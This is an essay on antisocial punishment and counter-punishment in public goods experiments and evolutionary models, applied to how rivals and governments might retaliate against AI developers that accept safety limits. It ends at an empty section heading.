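# Antisocial punishment and retaliation against safety-constrained AI actors

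## What antisocial punishment is and how it could apply to AI

Antisocial punishment means accepting a loss to reduce the payoff of someone who contributed at least as much to a common good as the punisher did. Economists had earlier found that people in experiments will spend their own money to fine those who benefit from a common pool without paying into it, and that the fines often keep contributions up. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reported the results of one experiment run in 16 cities. In some of the cities, people fined generous players about as heavily as stingy ones.

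Others have since applied the idea outside the laboratory. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) models a public that will not defend its institutions and penalises those who do, and compares that public to antisocial punishers. The idea could also apply to AI. Developers who refuse certain uses of their models, governments that impose safety rules and people who campaign for such rules have all met opponents who spend money or political capital against them. Whether this opposition is antisocial punishment, ordinary competition or a fair response to a bad rule is open to dispute, partly because definitions that are exact in the laboratory are much less so elsewhere.

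### A worked round

The experiment is a public goods game. Each player keeps money or puts it in a common pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool, and everyone receives an equal share regardless of what they put in. In Herrmann and colleagues' version, four players start with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but is a net loss of 0.6 for the player who contributes it. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes.

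Suppose three players each contribute all 20 of their tokens and a fourth contributes none. The pool holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player, so the contributors end with 24 and the free rider, who kept 20, ends with 44. If the free rider had also contributed everything, all four would have ended with 32. Holding back therefore earned the free rider 12 tokens and cost each of the others 8.

After seeing what everyone gave, players can spend tokens to punish one another. Each token spent takes three from the target, and a player can spend up to ten on any one target. The table shows three possible cases for one contributor, A.

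| | Contributor A | Contributors B and C (each) | Free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the pool pays out | 24 | 24 | 44 |
| A pays 5 to fine the free rider | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| The free rider pays 5 to fine A instead | 9 | 24 | 39 |
| A fines the free rider, who fines A back | 4 | 24 | 24 |

A engages in prosocial punishment by paying to fine the free rider. Prosocial punishment means paying to reduce the payoff of someone who contributed less than the punisher did. The fine leaves the free rider with 29 tokens, fewer than the 32 they would have had if they had contributed, so a free rider who expects the fine has a reason to contribute next time. B and C would gain from that contribution without having paid for the fine. Economists call this second-order free-riding, and it is the standard explanation of why too few people punish.

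When the free rider pays to fine A, that is antisocial punishment. The free rider loses 5 tokens and adds nothing to the pool, but their lead over A grows from 20 tokens to 30. A learns that giving is expensive, since contributing 20 tokens had already cost A 12 on balance and the fine raises that to 27. The punisher doesn't have to be a free rider, because the definition only compares the two players' contributions. It would also be antisocial punishment if B paid to fine A, who gave exactly as much.

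Counter-punishment means punishing someone because they punished, or because one believes they did. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage in which players learned who had fined them and could fine them in return. In groups that he reshuffled every round, players retaliated against a quarter of the 136 fines. Average contributions in those groups barely changed, from 3.59 tokens out of 20 without any punishment to 3.77 with both punishment and counter-punishment. In a comparison session where players could punish but not retaliate, contributions rose from 6.9 to 10.4. Each session had only 12 players, but his explanation that people punish less when they expect retaliation is plausible enough.

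Antisocial punishment and counter-punishment overlap. In the last row of the table, the free rider punishes someone who gave more, in response to a fine, so the act is both. The players in the 16 cities never learned who had fined them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess, and the obvious guess was a high contributor.

### What a contribution is in AI

In AI, the contribution is restraint whose benefit others share. A safety-constrained actor is a developer, government or AI agent that accepts limits on what it builds, sells or does to reduce harm to others. An unconstrained actor is a competitor of the same kind that does not accept those limits. Such restraint resembles putting tokens in a pool because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, many of the harms from AI systems fall on third parties, so a company that prevents them bears the cost and gets only part of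 the benefit. Companies are therefore tempted to free-ride. A company gains when its competitors improve their security, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, but would rather not pay to improve its own.

A safety-constrained actor's alignment tax is the money, speed or capability it gives up by keeping its limits. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) expresses this tax in a simple payoff formula, though it doesn't use the term. Two teams divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays *c* for precautions, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves *s* times as fast. When a safe team competes with an unsafe one, the safe team receives *b*/(*s*+1) − *c* and the unsafe team receives *sb*/(*s*+1). With illustrative values of *b* = 10, *s* = 1.5 and *c* = 1, the safe team gets 3 and the unsafe team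 gets 6, whereas two safe teams would get 4 each. The tax therefore consists of the money spent on precautions and the business lost to a faster rival, neither of which is punishment. In the token game, the tax corresponds to the 12 tokens A lost by giving, and the further 15 A lost were retaliation.

That formula has no term for the harm that the precautions prevent, but whether punishing a cautious actor is antisocial depends partly on who would have suffered that harm. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between Safe development and a faster, better-paid Unsafe kind. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback only for the player who made them. Playing Safe in that race is therefore prudent rather than generous, and fining a Safe player would not be antisocial punishment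 in the sense used here, because there is no common good to contribute to.

Safety that customers pay for is also a poor fit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which several firms build products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because nobody fully compensates it for the benefit it creates further down the chain, and only the uncompensated part of that benefit looks like a contribution.

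*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two things that are easily confused in a race between AI labs: the hazard that each lab's speed imposes on everyone, and the contest for the prize. A lab that slows down on its own reduces the hazard for its rivals and improves their chances of winning the prize. Rivals should welcome this, so it is rather puzzling why any of them would retaliate, at a loss to themselves, to stop it.

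One answer is that safety-constrained actors often try to bind others as well as themselves. A legislator who proposes a safety law, or an advocate who campaigns for one, wants everyone to contribute and wants penalties for those who don't. In the game, this is closer to A fining another player than to A paying into the pool, and spending money to oppose such a person is closer to counter-punishment. Rivals may also fear voluntary restraint, though less strongly, if they expect customers or governments to start demanding it from them.

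### Four tests for a real case

Calling a political or commercial act antisocial punishment requires a yes to each of four questions:

1. Does the target bear a cost for others' benefit?
2. Does the punisher pay?
3. Is the act a response to the constraint itself?
4. Does the act go beyond declining to deal or competing?

The question about what the target gives up excludes limits that require no sacrifice and limits that mainly serve the actor who keeps them. For example, a large developer might support a licensing rule because it can afford the paperwork and smaller competitors cannot. Opponents of AI regulation often make this charge, and when it is true, the developer does not count as a contributor.

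In *Punishment*, a review of the experimental and field evidence, Raihani and Bshary (2019) prefer definitions on which punishers leave themselves worse off, at least temporarily, because harming others at no loss to themselves would need little explanation. The word "temporarily" matters a good deal in politics, where retaliators can gain later. A company that spends millions against a bill's sponsor and then benefits from the bill's repeal still meets the definition, because it spent the money before it gained anything. The repeal is a private return to retaliation, meaning something the retaliator itself gains from the act. Such returns need to be accounted for separately because profit changes how people punish.

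*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports a game in which one player either kept $20 or split it equally with a second, and a third could then fine the first. Some of the third players earned a five-cent bonus for each fine. These paid punishers fined selfish players more often than unpaid punishers did (72% against 51%), but they also fined players who had shared equally more often (23% against 8%). Sharing dropped as soon as paid punishers were introduced, before anyone had been fined. If that carries over outside the game, people who see a punisher profiting will doubt that good behaviour protects them.

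Whether an act responds to the constraint is the hardest thing to establish, and examining the punisher's motives is the wrong way to do it. Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely motive in most of their cities, but they also list a taste for dominance, resentment of do-gooders who make others look bad, suspicion of anyone who seems too generous, and a wish to make the target give more. They mention conformity too, though the title of *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* suggests otherwise. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) tried to separate such motives by giving 2,010 people in Britain and the United States twelve chances to punish across six games. Some people punished players who had done no harm, but nobody punished only those players.

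Rivalry does not fully explain antisocial punishment either. If people punish cooperators to get ahead of them, they should stop when each token they spend destroys only one of the cooperator's, since the gap between them then stays the same. Raihani and Bshary report that antisocial punishment is extremely rare at that ratio, but Claessens and colleagues looked for such a drop and did not find it.

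It is more practical to ask whether the act would have happened if the target had not adopted the constraint. Relevant evidence includes the act's timing, the punisher's public statements, and how similar actors without the constraint were treated. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* distinguishes revenge, which targets whoever punished others earlier and not necessarily the player with the highest profits, from rivalry, which gives a player reason to punish the most profitable one. An attack on a market leader that has strict safety limits may therefore have nothing to do with those limits.

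The last question excludes ordinary refusals and rivalry. Raihani and Bshary suggest that laboratory games may exaggerate people's appetite for punishment because they offer few alternatives, whereas in everyday life people can withhold help or leave. A customer who dislikes a developer's usage limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over the Claude models, can buy elsewhere, which is not in itself punishment. A customer who also presses third parties to drop the developer is doing more than refusing to buy. Racing harder is competition rather than punishment, even if it makes a rival lose. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, for example, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and players who had fallen behind chose it more than players who were ahead.

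The border between punishment and competition may not be sharp, since Raihani and Bshary's main argument is that punishment is often a form of competition, a way to finish level with the target or ahead. A workable rule is to ask how the act is supposed to benefit the actor. A better product takes a rival's customers by serving them and would be worth launching even if the rival came to no harm, whereas a campaign to have the rival blacklisted achieves nothing unless the rival is worse off.

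### Opponents may be enforcing a different norm

One objection is that people who fight a safety rule usually think the rule is harmful. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. People who believe this see a developer that holds back, or a state that makes its developers hold back, as draining the common pool, and they regard the money they spend to prevent this as prosocial punishment.

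The laboratory game is designed so that players can't disagree about whether contributing helps the group, because they all know that each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player. But nobody knows how much benefit a safety rule brings, and some informed people think it does more harm than good.

Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) studied a milder form of the problem in *Normative conflict and feuds*. They gave players different benefits from the same public good, so that more than one rule about how much each player should contribute was plausible. One player might think that everyone should give equally, another that those who gain most should give most. Punishment was then much more likely to set off counter-punishment and a feud than when everyone benefited equally, so a feud can start without anyone being malicious. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation,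 but the cost of feuding used up the whole gain.

Norms can differ more radically than that. The blog essay *Anti-social Punishment*, by a writer from Slovakia, describes how the law under communism treated stealing from the state as a serious crime, while ordinary people felt entitled to take common property and often ostracised anyone who reported it. An outsider would classify the informer as a prosocial punisher and the neighbours as antisocial ones, even though the neighbours thought they were punishing a betrayal.

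The objection is sound, and it means the four tests can classify conduct but can't settle who is right about the rule. One test is whether the target gives something up for the sake of others, not whether those others end up better off, which in AI is usually what is in dispute. A mistaken safety law can therefore pass that test. Spending money to defeat the law could meet all four tests and still be good policy, even though "antisocial" sounds like a condemnation.

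## The experiment in 16 cities

Most of what economists know about the extent of antisocial punishment comes from an experiment that Herrmann and colleagues ran with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were similar in age, had middle-class backgrounds and usually did not know one another. They played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The rules were the same everywhere, including the three-for-one fines, so any large difference between cities had to come from the players and what they expected of one another.

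### Contributions with and without punishment

The table ranks the cities from most to least antisocial punishment by students and gives each city's average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
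| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

Students fined free riders to a fairly similar extent everywhere, and the differences between cities were only weakly significant. Antisocial punishment varied far more. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021), a reanalysis of the same data, sorts the players by whom they punished. In Boston, 14% of players punished high contributors, compared with more than half in Athens.

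Without punishment, the students in Muscat, Minsk and Dnipropetrovsk gave slightly more than those in Boston. The Boston students gave more only once players could fine each other. The cities' ranking by antisocial punishment was then almost the exact reverse of their ranking by contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would be a perfect reversal).

Earlier experiments of this type in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment raised contributions. Herrmann and colleagues found at least a weakly significant rise in 11 cities and no significant change in the other five.

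### How the gain disappeared

Punishment raises contributions partly by getting free riders to give more, and this effect was much weaker in the cities with a lot of antisocial punishment. Fu and Putterman estimate in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* that each token a higher contributor spent on fining a player raised that player's next contribution by 1.6 tokens in Boston but only 0.4 in Muscat. One likely reason is that free riders have little to gain by contributing more if they expect to be fined for high contributions too. Another is that people in some places may feel less ashamed of being fined.

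Antisocial fines also affected the contributors who received them, but the response varied. Fu and Putterman's city-by-city estimates show a clear drop in the target's next contribution after antisocial punishment in five cities, including Minsk, Muscat and Bonn, but no detectable effect in Boston. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, report that nearly 80% of players who had received no fine repeated their previous contribution. After an antisocial fine, only about 40% did, and players were roughly as likely to raise their contribution as to lower it.

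In cities where antisocial punishment turned out to be common, players already gave less in the first round of the game with punishment, before anyone had been fined. This was probably partly because they expected antisocial punishment. *Homo homini lupus?*, a review of research on antisocial punishment by Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), describes a comparison of Swiss and Russian players who could predict quite accurately how much of it to expect. The option to punish raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Russia, where the drop came mostly from the top contributors giving less.

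The link between antisocial punishment and low contributions also holds within cities. Herrmann and colleagues compared 273 groups and found that groups contributed about 2.2 tokens less per player in the later rounds for each additional point of average antisocial punishment. The difference was still about 1.3 tokens when they compared groups only with others in the same city, so national culture can't explain the whole link. However, groups that contribute little for some other reason might also punish more erratically.

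### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues used two measures of the students' societies to explain the differences between cities. The first is the strength of civic norms, based on an international survey in which people say how justifiable they find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second is a rule-of-law index, which reflects how much people trust the police, the courts and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either measure was low, and each still predicted it after accounting for the other. Players fined free riders more heavily where civic norms were strong, but the rule of law made no clear difference to those fines.

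The researchers think private punishment works best alongside trusted public institutions and is a poor substitute for them. People who trust the courts learn to shun revenge, and people who disapprove of fare dodging have little reason to punish someone for contributing to the group.

That may be right, but the correlations rest on only 15 countries at most, since two of the 16 cities are Swiss. Sylwester and colleagues add that antisocial punishment is associated with lower national income, less democracy, greater inequality of power and a more collectivist culture. These conditions tend to occur together, so this experiment can't show which of them matters. Bryson and colleagues point out that causation could also run the other way, if a habit of attacking generous people helps keep institutions weak.

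### Is it revenge?

On the revenge account, free riders who have been fined retaliate by fining high contributors in the next round. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, had already looked for the causes of such fines in several earlier experiments. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) credit them with evidence that most of these fines are a kind of "blind revenge".

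If revenge explains antisocial punishment, players should punish high contributors more after being fined themselves. They did, and the effect was strong, when all 16 cities were analysed together. But the city-by-city results fit this explanation less well, because the effect was detected more often in cities with less antisocial punishment. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* points out that of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, only Samara and Seoul showed a significant link with fines received in the previous round. Five of the other eight showed one: Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen.

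Bryson and colleagues found antisocial punishment in the first round, before anyone could have been taking revenge for an earlier fine. The Swiss and Russian comparison used single-round games, which leave no opportunity for revenge, and the Russian players still punished cooperators more than the Swiss did.

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* also reports a new experiment with 192 students at the University of Haifa in Israel. Some stayed in the same group for six rounds, while others never met the same player twice. If antisocial punishment were aimed at getting revenge on particular people, it should have been lower among players who never met again. It was about the same in both conditions and unrelated to the fines a player had received in the previous round.

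The lack of a detected difference in Haifa is only weak evidence that none exists, because the comparison has few independent observations (18 fixed groups and only five sessions of strangers). There is also some evidence of revenge in Zurich, where players were 14 percentage points more likely to punish only high contributors after receiving a fine than after a round without one.

The evidence suggests that revenge accounts for some antisocial punishment, but probably not for most of it in cities such as Muscat and Athens. The 16-city experiment may also understate the role of revenge, because players could only guess who had punished them. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, let players at the University of York fine those who had just fined them. People who had punished low contributors lost about as much to this retaliation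 as people who had punished high ones. Some of the decisions came from teams of three who discussed them by text chat, and emotion was the only motive in the chats that predicted retaliation. In politics and business, targets usually know who punished them, so revenge may well play a larger part there than in the 16 cities.

### Is fining free riders altruistic?

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* also questions the usual explanation of why punishment helps, which is that public-spirited people deter free riders at their own expense. In the 16-city data, the people whose contributions rose most were already cooperators. More than half of their increase came in the first round with punishment, when players chose their contributions before anyone had been fined, so the prospect of punishment apparently had more effect than punishment itself.

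This is consistent with fines deterring free riders, who did tend to give more after being fined. Some of that increase is to be expected, since someone who gives almost nothing can hardly give less. But it shifts attention to what cooperators expect once fines become possible, and away from how free riders react to them.

The same study divides players into four types: those who never punish, those who punish only low contributors, those who punish only high contributors, and those who punish both. In most cities, those who punished only high contributors were a small minority. Most of the people who fined high contributors also fined low ones, spent about as much on each, and gave roughly half their own tokens, so they hardly fit the picture of a resentful free rider. The study calls them "norm-keepers", on the theory that they punish anyone who strays from a middling standard.

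Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same*, analysed the same data differently and reached a similar conclusion. They classed contributions as low or high relative to the median in each group. Players used 46% of their chances to punish low contributors, 18% of their chances to punish high contributors and 8% of their chances to punish those at the median. On average in all 16 cities, the group members who punished low contributors most often also tended to punish high contributors most often. How much people gave when nobody could punish them was unrelated to how often they later punished free riders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that punishers are unusually public-spirited.

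Their own experiment, with 160 people in Sweden, included rounds in which another member of the group chose a player's contribution. The player paid the cost, while the person who chose shared in the benefit. Players could then fine whoever had chosen for them, and they were much more likely to do so when that person had contributed a lot of the player's money than when they had contributed a little. Among people who had previously fined low contributors and never high ones, 60% fined someone at least once for being generous on their behalf.

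Of these experiments, this one is the most like a safety law. A legislator who requires developers to test their models, for example, decides what others must give up. The developers may be angry at the legislator without objecting to contributions in general, and they may be willing to punish companies that neglect safety. The comparison is imperfect, since a law binds everyone at once and the legislator may suffer politically for it, but it suggests that advocates of mandatory rules should expect more retaliation than developers who restrain only themselves.

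### "Perverse" and "normal" punishment

Players in the 16 cities could see how their own contribution compared with everyone else's, but fines were anonymous, so they could not tell whether a fine they received was antisocial.

Fu and Putterman therefore also classify fines by comparing the target's contribution with the group average. Punishment is "normal" if the target gave less than the average and "perverse" if the target gave the average or more. Suppose four players give 2, 6, 14 and 18 tokens, so the average is 10. If the player who gave 2 fines the one who gave 6, the fine is antisocial but normal. If the player who gave 18 fines the one who gave 14, it is prosocial but perverse.

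These are ways of predicting harm, not theories of motive. If the harm depends on who punishes, a fine from someone who gave less than the target should discourage the target from giving, whether the target is above or below the average. If it depends on the target's own position, the same fine should encourage a target below the average to give and discourage one above it. The table gives the estimated change in the target's next contribution for each token spent on fining them, with all 16 cities pooled.

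| | Punisher gave more than the target | Punisher gave the same or less |
|---|---|---|
| Target below the group average | +0.62 | +0.23 |
| Target at or above the group average | −0.06 | −0.37 |

The effect of a fine depended on how much its target had given. Even antisocial fines raised contributions when the target had given less than average, presumably because the target assumed that a more generous player had sent the fine. That assumption would usually have been right, since about 90% of fines on low contributors in the most cooperative cities, and roughly 75% in the less cooperative ones, came from people who had given more than the target. Fines on high contributors lowered contributions when the punisher had given the same or less, but had no detectable effect when the punisher had given more.

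Herrmann and colleagues' main result holds under either definition, because the cities with a large share of antisocial punishment also had a large share of perverse punishment (the correlation is 0.93). The definition does affect how individual acts are interpreted. In some cases of antisocial punishment, the lowest contributor punishes the second lowest. Bryson and colleagues interpret this as a free rider trying to get someone else to contribute, which is selfish but can still help the group.

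### Spite and competition

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression, driven by competition for status. Many people care more about being ahead of others than about being rich, and a fine that takes three times what it costs helps them get ahead. If the argument is right, antisocial punishment should disappear when a fine costs the punisher as much as it takes from the target.

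The evidence on how price affects antisocial punishment is mixed. Sylwester and colleagues describe a Swiss experiment in which it disappeared when punishing cost punishers as much as their targets lost, and an American one in which free riders punished cooperators regardless of price. In a third experiment, with Dutch speakers, antisocial fines made up 28% of all punishment when fines were cheap, about 20% when punishers lost as much as their targets, and 13% when punishers lost three times as much. Someone punishing to get ahead of the target would never make that last trade, since it leaves the punisher further behind. Some of these players may have been angry or careless.

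Other experiments suggest that the aim is to reduce the target's payoff rather than to send a message. In one that Sylwester and colleagues cite, players could express disapproval without taking any money. They still rebuked free riders, but they stopped punishing people who gave more than they did. This is also evidence against the norm-keeper theory, because someone who wanted to bring generous players back to a middling standard could have rebuked them. In another experiment, people could pay one dollar to deduct as much as they liked from someone who had divided a sum of money with them. Two thirds of those who punished deducted more than was needed to make the two payoffs equal, which suggests that they wanted to come out ahead. The targets in that experiment were not necessarily generous, so it shows only that competitive punishers exist.

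*Punishment Without Crime* (2013) reports experiments in several regions of Russia and a statistical attempt to separate the motives for punishing. Disapproval of what others had contributed explained only a minority of punishment. Much of the rest came from a wish to outperform the other players or from fear that they were about to punish. Players in the 16 cities all decided on fines at the same time, so a pre-emptive fine couldn't stop another player's fine, but it did keep the punisher from falling behind. Pre-emption would also explain antisocial punishment in a first round, when players have no earlier fines to avenge.

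Status is harder to test than price because players cannot gain any in an anonymous game. Those who punish to look strong would have to be acting on habits from outside the laboratory. They also may not see generous people as rivals. Bryson and colleagues found less antisocial punishment in cities where more students gave all 20 tokens in the first round of their first game without punishment, the opposite of what resentment of generous people would produce. The researchers suggest that giving everything marks the giver as a trusted member of the group, but students may equally have held back in cities where they expected to suffer for giving.

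No single motive explains all the punishment. Competition and fear explain punishment in the first round and some of how punishment changes with its price. Revenge explains some of the punishment in later rounds, and many people seem ready to punish anyone who annoys them. In a real dispute, then, the fact that someone retaliated is weak evidence of why they did.

### From students to companies and governments

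The players were all undergraduates, but their youth probably doesn't explain the antisocial punishment. Sylwester and colleagues describe a study of urban and rural Russians in which it was high and unrelated to age. People with university degrees and members of voluntary organisations did more of it than others.

In the York experiment, Kamei and Tabero found that teams punished and retaliated in much the same way as individuals, so discussion did not noticeably reduce either behavior. Companies and governments also decide collectively, but they are very different from three students chatting for a minute. A company has lawyers and shareholders, and a ministry must answer to a parliament.

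The stakes are an obvious difference. In York, spending the maximum of ten points on one target cost 30 pence. People may act on a grudge for 30 pence but not if they would lose their job over it. But larger sums don't necessarily make retaliation less likely, because a company can hope to gain from retaliating, while the students gained nothing from it within the round.

Anonymity protected players from retaliation, which should make antisocial punishment more common in the laboratory than in public. But it also prevented players from building a reputation by punishing, which a company or government may want to do if it expects to face more critics later. Anonymity also affects how the target interprets the punishment. A developer that knows an attack comes from a less careful rival is unlikely to conclude that it should be more careful, so the accidental benefit that Fu and Putterman found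 would probably disappear without anonymity.

The students also had no one to appeal to. In *Second-Party and Third-Party Punishment in a Public Goods Experiment* (Zhou, Jiao and Zhang, 2016), independent bystanders who were given the power to punish used it more often and more severely than group members did, but less antisocially, and contributions rose further. Courts and regulators can play that role for companies, but only while they remain bystanders. A government that buys AI systems or wants its own country's developers to win has a stake in the outcome. Between governments, there is often no bystander with the power to punish.

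Boston's students did the least antisocial punishing, but they were strangers dividing tokens under rules that nobody could lobby to change, so the ranking of cities is a poor forecast for their countries' industries. The way the gain disappeared in the other cities is more likely to carry over. If cautious actors expect punishment for restraint, the threat of punishment for recklessness deters much less, and some of them will become less cautious before anyone has retaliated.

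## Evolutionary models in which defectors may punish cooperators

Antisocial fines leave the punisher poorer, so it is hard to explain how people acquired the habit. Evolutionary game theorists study such puzzles by simulating a population in which strategies compete. Players tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try a new strategy, and the researchers calculate which strategies become common. Most early models of punishment allowed only cooperators to punish, so they could not explain why students in Muscat or Athens fined high contributors.

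### A game that players can leave

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, let players of the public goods game contribute, free-ride, or stay out and receive a small fixed income. Modellers call players who stay out "loners" and free-riders "defectors".

In the main example, the model draws five players at random from a population of 100. A contribution costs 1 and triples in value, the participants share the total equally, and a loner, who stays out, receives 1. Each player ends with 2 if all five contribute and 0 if all five defect, so joining is better than staying out only if enough of the others contribute. If only one player joins, there is no game and that player also receives 1.

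Without punishment, the population moves in a cycle. Defectors earn more than cooperators and replace them. Once nearly everyone defects, players earn more by staying out than by taking part, so they leave. The few who still take part then meet in very small groups, where contributing is profitable. In a pair, a contributor gets back 1.5 for every 1 put in. Cooperators spread, the groups grow, and defecting becomes profitable again. Averaged over time, 39% of the population cooperates, 13% defects and 48% stays out.

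Hauert and colleagues then added punishers, who contribute and also give up 0.3 to take 1 from each defector in their group. A defector among four punishers ends with −1.6, while each punisher ends with 1.1. Punishers can become established when most players are loners, because groups are then small and fining defectors reduces a punisher's payoff only slightly. The population spent 72% of its time with everyone a punisher and only 5% with everyone a defector. Without the option to stay out, defectors took over completely, even though cooperators could still punish them.

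The model allows very few strategies, though. Only contributors can fine anyone, so defectors and loners cannot fine cooperators in any version. In the main version, punishers fine only defectors. In one variant, they also fine cooperators who fail to punish, which makes little difference. In another, they fine loners, and the punishers' share falls from 72% to 40%.

### Adding the missing strategies

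Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, used the same game as Hauert and colleagues but let any type of player punish any other. Each strategy combines one choice in the game (cooperate, defect or stay out) with three yes-or-no decisions: whether to punish cooperators, defectors and loners. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Hauert and colleagues had allowed four of them.

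A player's payoff has three parts:

- **The game.** A cooperator receives *rcC*/(*C* + *D*) − *c*, where *c* is the cost of contributing, *r* is the multiplier, and *C* and *D* are the numbers of cooperators and defectors in the group. A defector receives the same without subtracting *c*. A loner receives the fixed income σ.
- **Fines received.** The player loses β for every other group member who punishes players of that type.
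- **Fines imposed.** The player pays γ for every other group member they punish.

At each step, one randomly chosen player usually copies another player's strategy, but occasionally picks one of the 24 strategies at random. The chance of copying a particular player is proportional to *e* raised to that player's payoff, so a player whose payoff is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

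Rand and Nowak first assume that random picks are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next appears. Almost all the time, then, everyone uses the same strategy, and the outcome depends on how likely a single newcomer is to take over. In a population of *M* players, that probability is

1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ *g*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ), with *k* running from 1 to *M* − 1 and *i* from 1 to *k*.

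Here *f*ᵢ is *e* raised to the newcomers' average payoff when there are *i* of them, and *g*ᵢ is the corresponding value for the existing players. If the two strategies always earn the same payoff, the probability is 1 in *M*. Rand and Nowak calculated this probability for every pair of strategies and used the results to work out how much time the population spends with each strategy.

Suppose 99 loners who punish cooperators meet one newcomer who cooperates, with the same costs and fines as in Hauert and colleagues' example. The newcomer has nobody to cooperate with, so it receives the loner's income of 1 and pays four fines of 1, ending with −3. Each loner meets the newcomer in 4 games out of 99, so punishing lowers its average payoff by 0.012. Players are therefore about 54 times as likely to copy one of the loners as the newcomer. If the loners had not punished, the newcomer would have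 earned as much as they did, and two cooperators would have earned 2 each whenever they met.

### Frequencies with and without the restriction

The table gives averages, rounded to whole percentages, over 100,000 random combinations of the multiplier, the loner's income, the cost of punishing and the size of the fine. The lower rows show the frequency of strategies that punish each type, and a strategy can punish more than one type.

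| | No punishment | Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | Anyone may punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defectors | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Loners | 48% | 8% | 37% |
| Strategies that punish cooperators | – | – | 40% |
| Strategies that punish defectors | – | 78% | 41% |
| Strategies that punish loners | – | – | 37% |

Punishment more than doubled cooperation when only cooperators could punish. When everyone could, cooperation fell back to its level without punishment and stayed below half in more than 98% of the combinations.

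Three strategies each took up about a fifth of the time: loners who punish only cooperators, cooperators who punish only defectors, and defectors who punish only loners. Each punishes the type of player that would otherwise replace it. Punishment therefore protects whichever strategy is already established and does not particularly favor cooperation. Loners account for about four fifths of the strategies that punish cooperators, and defectors for nearly all the rest.

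The 40% figure for strategies that punish cooperators measures how common the readiness to punish them is, and is a poor guide to how often anyone is fined. Where everyone is a loner, there are no cooperators to fine, so being ready to fine them doesn't lower anyone's payoff. The figure is also below the 50% that chance would produce, since half of the 24 strategies punish cooperators. Rand and Nowak's figures for each type of player are better evidence of selection. About 85% of loners would punish cooperators, compared with 27% of defectors and practically no cooperators.

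Cooperators were most common when contributions were multiplied by a large factor and fines were very small. In the parameter combinations where cooperators made up more than 65% of the population, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall. When fines were heavy, any established strategy could keep newcomers out. Rand and Nowak connect this to the differences between countries in the 16-city experiment. Corruption makes public works more expensive, so people in countries with a weak rule of law may have formed their habits where contributing yields little. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the data.

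Rand and Nowak also ran the model without the option to stay out, which players in the 16 cities lacked too. Nearly the whole population then defected, and half of the defectors were willing to punish cooperators. These earned the same as the other defectors because they had nobody to punish. Rand and Nowak concede that this version can't explain why real players cooperate in such games. They suggest that people formed their habits in situations they could leave.

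Some public goods are impossible to opt out of, and Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example. A hazard that AI developers create for everyone would be another, because a company that leaves the market still faces the risk its former rivals create. In both models, defectors win when participation is compulsory, even if only cooperators can punish, so antisocial punishment isn't needed to explain why restraint fails in such cases.

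### Testing the model on people

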